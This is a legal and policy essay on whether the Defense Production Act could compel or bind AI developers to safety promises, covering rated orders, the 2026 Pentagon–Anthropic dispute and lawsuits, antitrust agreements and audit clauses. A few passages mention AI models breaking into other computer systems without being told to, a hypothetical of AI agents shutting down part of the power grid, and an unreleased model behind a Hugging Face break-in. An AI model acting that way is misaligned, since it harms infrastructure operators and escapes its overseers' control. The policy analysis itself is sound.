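Requiring a company to commission an independent assessment probably stretches the section too far. The company would have to choose an outside firm, pay it and give that firm access to its systems. The order would mainly direct how the company runs its business, and obtaining information would be almost incidental. Biden's order sought only test results and left companies to arrange the testing. The Act's existing regulations offer little support for going further. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's rules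 in the Code of Federal Regulations describe audits as "official actions" in which the agency examines records to ensure compliance with the Act. That description covers an official checking a company's books, but not a company having to buy an audit of its own product.

The government could still press companies to keep their safety commitments by asking questions. BIS could ask every developer whether it has an outside auditor, who pays the auditor, which systems the auditor has seen and which problems remain unfixed. A company without an auditor would have to say so, and willfully refusing to answer would be a crime. This might embarrass a company into keeping its promise, but the answers would normally stay confidential, so only a few officials would see them.

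Officials could also do some of the auditor's work themselves by inspecting the company's records, questioning its engineers under oath and checking whether its monitoring logs match its claims. This would be more independent than the accord's arrangement, in which the company picks its auditor. But it would take a lot of skilled staff, and an office as small as CAISI could hardly do it for every frontier developer.

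Record-keeping may be the most practical use of the section. The government could require developers to keep logs of their safety tests, security incidents and monitoring failures, so that an auditor or official could examine them a year later. The requirement would still need a defense purpose, so logs about hacking or biological weapons would be much easier to justify than logs about everything an auditor might want to see.

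## Whether a government order can dictate how a model is built or released

The government can use Section 705 to get answers from a company, but not to make it change a model or hold one back. To do that, a president would have to use the power in Title I to give orders. The best evidence on how far that power reaches comes from a dispute in which officials wanted fewer safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

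### What section 101 lets the president order

Section 101(a) lets the president give defense contracts priority through rated orders, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defense needs. He can require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept a defense contract.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, compares the priority power to jumping a queue, where the government gets the same product as everyone else, but sooner. Agencies routinely use this power, including for software, and it is well established. Compelled contracts and allocation go much further, and courts have hardly tested them. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian buyers, and the Trump and Biden administrations both redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. But Baker, a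 former military appeals judge, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since Korea.

Section 101(b) protects civilian buyers by requiring the president to find that a material is scarce and needed for defense before controlling its general distribution. He could probably make these findings about advanced AI chips in a shortage. Making them about a finished model would be much harder, because a developer can easily copy the model's weights, and giving the Pentagon a copy leaves just as many for everyone else. The scarce resource is the computing power to run the copies. The findings may not be needed if the government only wants to buy something for itself, since one purchase doesn't control the general market. The Congressional Research Service's wider reading, however, would require them there too.

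### How a rated order works

Most of the practical detail is in the Commerce Department's rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, which cover military programs, emergency preparedness, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Suppose a cloud company has promised 10,000 chips to a start-up from 1 March, and the Pentagon wants 4,000 of them on the same day. The process would go roughly like this:

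1. The Pentagon sends an order with a priority rating, a specific delivery date, a signature and a statement that this is a rated order for national defense. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
2. The company has 15 working days to accept or refuse in writing if the order has the ordinary rating, DO, and 10 if it has the higher one, DX. For emergency preparedness, an order can allow as little as six hours.
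3. If the company accepts, it tries to serve both customers. It has to delay the start-up only if it can't otherwise meet the Pentagon's date.
4. If it needs parts or services from other firms to fill the order, it places rated orders with them, and they have to give those orders priority too.

The company can't charge the Pentagon more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it can't deliver by the date, it must refuse but offer the earliest date it can manage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) also lists cases in which a company may refuse if it wants to, as long as it does not discriminate among customers. These are the ones most likely to matter to an AI developer:

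- The buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

Under the exception for own use, a developer could probably refuse to sell the Pentagon an unreleased model that it uses only in-house to help its own researchers.

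All of these exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could in principle remove them for a particular order. The company would then have to argue that the Act itself does not authorize such an order. AI falls under Commerce's rule, which lets a company refuse any service it does not in fact perform. That is more generous than the Transportation Department's version, which lets a company refuse a service only if it is not capable of performing it.

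A company can lawfully refuse an order for a permitted reason, but if it willfully refuses without such a reason, it risks criminal penalties and an injunction under Title I.

Section 707 protects a company from liability for complying with a rated order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The cloud company could therefore use it as a defense if the start-up sued over late chips. But the government does not have to cover the company's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for what they had paid to settle veterans' claims, although they had produced it under the Act. If the government ordered an AI developer to supply a model without its safeguards and the model then hurt someone, Section 707 might prevent the victim from recovering damages from the developer.

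### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. National security agencies had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public's. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

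In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

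Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to designate it as essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since Claude would have to be too dangerous for the government to buy and also essential to national security.

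Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so no court has had to decide whether one would have been lawful.

The Pentagon had a serious point about vendors' control over military uses of AI. Lee, Loring and Ryan criticize the threat in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (2026), but they accept that Congress, the courts and the chain of command, rather than AI vendors' contracts, normally hold the military to account. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier of critical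 AI reserves control over lawful uses.

It is less clear that the Pentagon objected to the safeguards themselves. On the day the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal respected the same two principles. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI relied on technical protections and on its own staff working alongside officials, rather than on contractual prohibitions. If so, the dispute with Anthropic may really have been about who had final authority.

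### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers similar risks from "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for its rationale, and had since backed away from the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close"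 to a deal. Lin also counted the threat to use the Defense Production Act against the government, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026). But Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* (2026) reported that she left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers, and that a government lawyer had said in July that the Pentagon planned to complete the switch by 30 September.

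Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, and that a supplier can be a risk under FASCSA without being hostile (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

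According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The California record makes this evidence look rather weak. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The claim about the military operation seems to come from an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

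The majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that standard, almost any AI supplier could be a risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA requires malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored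 the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling survives, the Pentagon can exclude a company from its contracts for insisting on a safety limit, without using the Defense Production Act.

### The same model on new terms, or a different model

Hegseth's threat could have led to two different orders. The government might have demanded Claude as it was, without the contractual limits, or demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards built in during training. The court record suggests that Hegseth meant the first, milder order, because the limits in dispute were only in the contract. Lee and colleagues therefore probably overstate the threat when they describe it as one to redesign the product's safety architecture.

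Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that the milder demand would change only the terms of sale, not the model's weights or capabilities. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the product and that it offers Claude to no one without them. It could also cite the rule that a company may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. This defense is slightly weaker because Anthropic had relaxed other terms for the military, but its Pentagon terms had always included these two limits.

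The government would have a stronger argument under the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favors the government. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

An order to retrain Claude would be weaker because it would require something Anthropic doesn't make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products the companies don't ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The Commerce Department's exception for items "not supplied" partly supports him.

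The way developers make models also helps Anthropic's case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot update a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new one to replace it. A Claude with its safeguards trained out would therefore be, fairly literally, a new product. Lee and colleagues add that its behavior would be unpredictable, which is undesirable in a weapon.

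The government does have one textual argument. The Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and a lawyer could describe retraining that way. The nearest precedent went against the government, though. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts carry out their work, to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case than the FBI did. A judge might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product, even without a constitutional objection.

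Because refusing an order could be a crime, Rozenshtein thinks a company would most likely obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The company would get a fairly quick answer, but one with less money or confidence might settle before then.

### Whether the argument works in both directions

The argument that the Act can't make a company build a different product also applies to an order for more safeguards, though it may appeal to people who want AI to be safer. If the Commerce Secretary ordered a developer to retrain a model so that it refused to help with cyberattacks, the developer could refuse for the same reason Anthropic could have, which is that it doesn't supply such a model.

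Lee and colleagues think the threat against Anthropic was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, and a paradoxical one for an administration that had promised deregulation. Telling a company which safeguards to remove regulates how it designs its product. A judge who accepted that power would find it hard to deny a later president the power to require that safeguards be added.

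The symmetry isn't perfect, and the biggest difference counts against safety orders. The Pentagon wanted to change what it was buying, whereas a safety order is mainly meant to change what everyone else gets, so the government can't rely on its position as a customer to justify one. Removing a limit also fits a law about supply because it gives the military more uses for a product. A safeguard helps supply only if it makes the product more reliable for defense.

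Safety orders have an advantage when the developer already provides the safeguard. A developer that tells its customers it monitors a model for hacking already supplies a monitored model, so an order for that model with the monitoring requires nothing new. The government could therefore use a voluntary pledge as evidence of what a company sells. The 2026 accord is poor evidence because its signers mostly wrote about what companies "should" do. A published safety framework of the kind California requires would be better evidence.

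It also matters whether the safeguard changes the model's weights, as training a model to refuse certain requests does. An audit or a log of security incidents doesn't change them, so the company can't easily claim that the government wants a different model. It could still object that it does not perform audits.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, FASCSA might apply more evenly than the Defense Production Act to models with too many limits and models with too few. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that the ruling focuses on whether a supplier could limit functions the government considers operationally necessary. If that is a supply-chain risk, a model that might break into other computer systems without being told to surely is one too, since FASCSA also covers "unwanted functionality". A future Defense Secretary could perhaps exclude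 models that no outsider had audited. But exclusion only puts pressure on companies that want military business, and it gives nobody a right to inspect the others.

### A rated order for an outside audit

The accord's promise of an outside auditor is a better candidate for a rated order than most safety promises, because it doesn't require a company to change its model. A government lawyer who wanted to enforce it might draft something like this:

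1. The Defense Department buys a year's access to the most capable model the company has on general sale, for use in protecting military networks.
2. The order has a DO rating and a delivery date of 1 June 2027.
3. Before delivery, an outside evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. The evaluator has no financial interest in the company, and the department approves the choice.
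5. The company gives the evaluator access to the model, its test results and its monitoring logs.
6. The evaluator reports to the department as well as to the company, and repeats the assessment for each major new version.
7. The department need not accept or pay for the model until the company has fixed any serious fault.

The purchase is routine. The audit terms are less so, but buyers often insist on inspecting what they buy, and the Pentagon already does something similar with AI. Before the department approved a new Claude model for use, it and outside cloud providers tested the model without Anthropic's supervision. An independent check of the safeguards would be another test of the same product. The company could probably charge for the audit, because the rule against higher prices applies only to comparable orders, and there may be no comparable order that includes one. If the auditing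 firm was busy, the company could place a rated order with it to get priority over other customers.

The company's best objection would be that an audit is not among its regular terms of sale. Commerce could override it, although the company might then sue. A signer of the accord would also find the objection awkward to make, since it has publicly endorsed outside audits. A large developer covered by the Illinois law will need an audit starting in 2028 anyway.

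Ordering only the audit from a developer would probably fail, because developers don't sell audits of themselves. The government could instead send a rated order to an auditing firm, but the firm would have no right to inspect the developer's systems.

The draft order would satisfy all three parts of the test for an enforceable promise, but only for the model the government buys. Some developers sell only to the public, so they have no government contract that could include an audit clause. The government could create one by placing a rated order, which companies must accept even if they have never worked for the government. But the purchase would have to promote national defense, and buying a few subscriptions to a companion chatbot to audit its maker would look like a pretext.

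A developer could also sell the government a separate version of its model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that cannot intervene and records risk scores Anthropic cannot see. An audit of Claude Gov would therefore miss some of the controls that matter most to the public.

A ban on release would be even harder to justify, because a priority order requires a company to deliver something. Under the draft order, the Pentagon could at most reject a faulty model, and the company could still sell it to everyone else. The government could try to delay a launch indirectly by ordering so much computing time that the company had none left for the public. That would be extremely expensive, and the company would have to delay other customers' orders only as much as needed to meet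 the delivery dates on the rated orders.

The allocation power is probably a poor fit for keeping an unaudited model off the market. Under its rules, Commerce can direct a company to stop producing an item or to stop using its facilities for a certain purpose. In theory, it could forbid a developer to use its data centers to offer an unaudited model to the public. But that would probably count as controlling general distribution in the civilian market, which requires the findings in section 101(b). Those findings deal with a shortage, where civilian demand makes it hard for the military to get something it needs. A president who wants to keep a model off the market has the opposite concern, that too many people would have it.

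A government lawyer might reply that section 101(b) mentions only "material", and that access to a model over the internet is a service. But that reading would mean Congress limited the president's control over the sale of copper while leaving him free to decide which software services Americans may use. Even if the argument worked, it would be weakest for openly released models, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. The Act's definition of materials includes products, and downloadable weights are much closer to a product than a service.

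## Whether a negotiated agreement under the Act can bind its signers

The Defense Production Act's power to give orders is poorly suited to most safety promises, so a president might do better to bargain. The Act offers three ways to do so. AI companies could make an agreement with one another under government supervision, accept conditions so that a foreign investment can go ahead, or accept conditions in return for government help. No company has to enter any of these bargains, but some are much harder to leave than others.

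### How a voluntary agreement works

Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses may break antitrust law. Section 708 gives them a defense if the agreement helps national defense and the government supervises it. The U.S. Code sets out a long procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The president finds that some situation may directly threaten national defense or the programs that prepare for it. He can delegate the rest to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
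2. The official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before talking to any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to start those talks.
3. With the Attorney General's approval, the official issues rules on how companies may develop and carry out agreements. The public can comment on the rules first.
4. The official chairs meetings with the companies, and the Attorney General and the FTC chairman attend or send someone. The public gets seven days' notice and may attend, unless the official closes the meeting to protect something like trade secrets. A full transcript goes to both agencies.
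5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
6. The agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it for another five.

Baker thought the section read as if lawyers had set out to make it "so confusing and unclear as to deter its use".

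Companies that complete this process have a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws. They must prove that they followed the rules and kept within the agreement's scope, and the government must have actively supervised the agreement. The defense fails if the other side shows that a company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* notes that courts have published no decisions on the defense, so its limits are unclear. The main alternative is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages for some joint research and standard-setting. It requires no government supervision but protects companies less.

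Section 708 provides a narrower defense against breach of contract claims. Suppose a developer has promised a bank a new model by March, and an agreement with its competitors delays the model until June. If the bank sues, the developer must show that the delay came mainly from something it did during an emergency to carry out the agreement. It must also limit the bank's losses as much as it can.

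### Permission without a duty

Section 708 does not require any company to join an agreement, and it sets no fine or prison term for breaking one. It does require close monitoring. Participants must keep records and agree in writing to let the sponsoring official, the Attorney General and the FTC inspect them. A federal employee must attend meetings held to carry out the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman must also check that participants are following its terms.

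A company that breaks its promise can lose the antitrust defense, but this is a weak penalty for most safety promises. If a signer stops using an outside auditor, it isn't doing anything antitrust law forbids, so it doesn't need the defense. The Attorney General can also change or end an agreement at any time, but that only changes what the companies may do together without antitrust risk and doesn't give any of them a new duty.

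The signers could try to write the agreement as a contract with one another, so that one company could sue another for breach. Section 708 neither provides for this nor expressly rules it out. It might not achieve much, because if Meta skipped an audit, for example, OpenAI would struggle to show what it had lost. A separate contract between each company and the government would be more reliable, because the government could specify its own remedies for breach. Each contract would bind the company to the common standard set in the voluntary agreement.

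The agreements made since 2020 have helped companies to supply more of something:

- On 17 August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored an agreement on medical supplies for the pandemic. It let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of protective equipment, vaccines and other goods, but only for activities that FEMA approved. Baker reports that FEMA's administrator had closed the meetings to protect confidential business information. FEMA gave August 2025 as the agreement's expiry date.
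- The Energy Department arranged an agreement among nuclear-fuel companies. According to Mondaq, they may coordinate on building capacity at every stage from mining and enrichment to recycling.
- The munitions agreements that Trump authorized in June 2026 would let suppliers share information about their supply chains and plan for shortages together. Michael Cadenazzi of the Pentagon said they could "essentially collude", as Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, reported.

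There was some earlier use, although Baker found no apparent record of it. The notes to section 708 in the U.S. Code mention voluntary agreements on small-business production pools that the government had approved by July 1953. A 1975 law also allowed existing agreements to continue.

During the pandemic, the voluntary agreement allowed companies to plan together, but when the government needed a supplier to put a particular order first, it used its priority powers under Title I. Baker reports that it did so 18 times in the second half of 2020 to direct raw materials to the makers of vaccines and treatments.

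### The request for an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a three-step proposal that begins with embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, in each company and giving them roughly the access an employee has to its systems and training. This goes further than the accord's outside auditor. A company can do it alone, but coordinating the pace of development requires competitors to agree with one another. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

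Others have described the industry's request as much broader. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill.

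AI companies that discuss safety face very different legal risks from those that agree to slow development. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but warns that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for his company's safety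 talks with Anthropic and Google.

An agreement to slow down is riskier because the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether a slowdown agreement would do that. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the French technology site Clubic that the labs had hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, and should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with later releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). His argument seems right if the catastrophe is likely enough, since a disaster could close a whole market. But a judge would have to estimate that risk, and the companies asking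 for permission would have most of the evidence.

There is also little federal guidance on cooperation among competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines in December 2024, and the Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Much of the opposition comes from people who suspect the companies' motives. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because new rules can keep out challengers. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer that signed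 the 2023 commitments, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for everyone.

If the three largest labs jointly decide how safe a model must be before release, they can choose a test that they have already passed and a newcomer cannot afford. *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that the same mechanism can keep out both dangerous models and competitors.

Section 708 would address part of this worry better than a simple exemption would. Its participants must be "reasonably representative" of the industry, so three large labs could not easily qualify by themselves. Officials would chair the talks, the public could read much of the record, and the Attorney General could end the arrangement. But the president and his appointees would control the process, so these safeguards would do little to reassure anyone who fears that this president would reward friendly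 companies.

Connor Martin, the former CFIUS official, thinks Trump's signature on the accord could plausibly signal that federal antitrust enforcers would leave the companies alone, as he writes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Even then, customers, competitors and states could still sue. Section 708 provides a defense against those cases too, but only if the president initiates the agreement and officials run the meetings. The accord's promise to "meet regularly" doesn't satisfy those conditions.

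### Whether slowing down can serve national defense

To approve a slowdown under section 708, a president would first have to connect it to national defense. Until 2009, the purpose of agreements under that section included "the expansion of productive capacity and supply" beyond what civilians needed. Congress replaced that phrase with the general purpose of helping to provide for the national defense. A slowdown doesn't expand supply, so the change removed what would have been the strongest textual objection to approving one.

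Congress also added a faster procedure in 2009 for agreements that respond to an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". Suppose AI agents shut down part of the power grid, and developers agree to suspend similar models while they look for the cause. That agreement would help defend infrastructure without producing anything. Even before such an event, a president could find that models capable of such an attack may pose a direct threat to national defense.

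The opposing argument is still fairly strong. The section's heading still refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the pandemic, munitions and nuclear-fuel agreements all fit that description. The armed forces also want better AI, so a slowdown could weaken defense in some ways and strengthen it in others. A president could reasonably decide that the benefit outweighs the harm, but other officials would have to agree, and Pentagon officials might not.

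The Attorney General's finding may be the bigger obstacle. Compare two agreements:

- No signer will train a more capable model for six months.
- No signer will release a model until an independent evaluator has checked whether it can break into power companies' networks.

The pause stops every signer, including one whose safeguards are already good. The release condition delays only companies whose models have not passed, and it lets them compete on how quickly they solve the problem. An Attorney General who thought the release condition would work could not easily find that the pause was necessary. The case for a pause therefore depends on showing that the danger arises before release, from training a model or using it inside the company, because a check at release would then come too late. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence of this, because an unreleased model was responsible for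 most of it.

An agreement on outside auditors would be easier to approve than either. The signers could promise to have an auditor by 1 June 2027 and agree on what makes the auditor independent, which records the auditor may see and how to report serious faults. This would settle most of what the accord leaves open. The companies would have to ensure that their common standard did not limit how thorough an audit could be. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

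Companies may not need section 708's antitrust defense to adopt an audit standard of this kind. The standard doesn't obviously restrict output, and antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. They would need the defense more if they also agreed to hold back every model that failed its audit. Either way, a signer could stop using its auditor without penalty unless a separate contract imposed one.

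### Conditions on foreign investment

Mitigation agreements under section 721 bind the companies that sign them. Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy 20% of an AI developer and take a seat on its board. If CFIUS, the foreign-investment committee, thinks the deal would endanger national security, it can negotiate or impose conditions, such as requiring the developer to keep the fund's staff away from model weights. Baker counted only six deals that presidents blocked outright between 1990 and 2021, all with links to China, but companies usually negotiate because the president can block the deal if they don't accept conditions.

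The committee's member agencies monitor these agreements, sometimes with an outside monitor or auditor. The committee's regulations allow penalties as large as the value of the deal. In 2024 the committee announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaching an agreement related to its merger with Sprint. A penalty tied to the size of a deal could matter even to a frontier developer, but Title I's $10,000 fine would not.

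Martin, who judged the accord by the standard of these agreements, does not claim that CFIUS could simply take it over. His objection to the accord's wording becomes clearer if one imagines how a CFIUS lawyer might rewrite the third layer:

1. By 1 June 2027, the company shall hire an outside evaluator whom the Defense Department has approved.
2. The evaluator shall have no other financial relationship with the company.
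3. The company shall give the evaluator every monitoring log and test result that the evaluator requests.
4. The evaluator shall send its findings to the department and the company on the same day.
5. The company shall fix each serious fault by a date the department approves.

An official could check each of these sentences against what the company had done. If the company had no evaluator on 2 June, it could not defend itself by saying that it still believed in audits.

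The committee can demand such terms only in deals it has the power to review. Section 721 covers mergers and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of a US business, and Congress widened it in 2018 to reach some smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. The committee can't review a developer's fundraising if all the money comes from Americans. It also generally can't review a foreign investor's purchase of a few shares on the stock market if the investor gets no board seat or access to technical information. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed for public offerings in 2026, so they may depend less on the large private investments that the committee can review.

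The conditions also have to address risks that come from the foreign investment. In the example above, the committee could readily demand an audit of who can access the model weights, since the fund might try to copy them. It would be harder to demand an audit of whether the model tries to break into other computers, because that risk doesn't depend on who owns the company. The government could connect this second audit to the deal by arguing that a foreign board member might press the company to weaken its controls. That argument might work for an investor with influence over the company, but it would look contrived for a small investor with none.

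Even a successful audit condition might not reassure the public much. Baker found that the committee's annual reports did not show how many mitigation measures it had taken or what they were. Officials would know whether the developer had kept its promise, but customers and competitors might not know the promise existed.

### Government help with conditions attached

The government could instead offer developers help they need in exchange for strict security duties, as the Institute for Progress proposed for data centers in 2025. The institute observed that developers invest too little in security because any company that spends enough to stop China's best hackers may fall behind its competitors. Under its proposal, the government would create "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build computing clusters of at least five gigawatts, each needing as much power as several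 nuclear plants produce. The government would help these companies with permits, financing and scarce equipment.

Part of that help would come from the Act, through priority for turbines and similar equipment under Title I and loans under Title III. The security duties would begin with existing federal standards, such as those for defense contractors and cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. The Institute for Progress accepts that these standards were not designed to protect AI data centers from the most capable attackers, so it also wants the government to help screen staff, test defenses and design secure buildings.

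Signing a contract in exchange for government help turns a promise into an ordinary contractual duty. Suppose a developer expects to wait until 2030 for its turbines, and the government can get them delivered in 2028. In return, the developer signs a contract to meet the security standards and have an outside auditor in place before the first turbine arrives. If the developer breaks the contract, the government can withdraw priority for the remaining turbines or demand early repayment of a loan. The contract can also require the developer to pay a fixed amount for each month it has no auditor. A company that wanted the power badly enough would probably accept all of these terms.

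The government would do better to spread its help over time, or to demand the audit before giving it. Once the turbines are running, a threat to withdraw priority has no force. A loan that the company repays over 15 years gives the government a remedy for much longer, unless the company can refinance it cheaply with a bank.

Giving a developer priority for turbines may also delay other customers. If the developer gets its turbines two years early, a utility or a factory may get its own late. The president would have to justify the priority as promoting national defense, which is easier for a data center that serves the armed forces than for one that mostly serves consumers. Baker suggests that the government might route energy to server farms under a separate power in section 101(c), which covers domestic energy supplies. That power has its own conditions, including three findings by the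 president.

Such a contract could include an auditor clause without much difficulty, and the clause could cover more than an investment condition because the government would not have to show that a foreign investor had created the risk. The auditor could examine both the protection of the weights and the controls that stop a model from attacking other systems, although the Institute for Progress proposed only security duties. The contract could also make the auditor's main conclusions public, which would help outsiders judge whether the company is keeping its commitments.

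The clause would bind only developers that accepted the help. A company that already had enough electricity, or could pay to move up the queue, could refuse. The companies training the largest models may still accept, because they need the most electricity and few of them can wait years for it. Smaller developers would mostly stay outside the scheme, including any that found a way to train dangerous models with less electricity.

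People who want AI development to slow down may have a more basic objection to this bargain, which is that the government would get better safeguards by helping companies build larger models sooner. If the audits work, that might still be a good trade, since companies will probably build many of these data centers anyway. But if the audits are superficial, the government will have sped up the development it was worried about and received very little in return.

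## Whether the courts would uphold such orders

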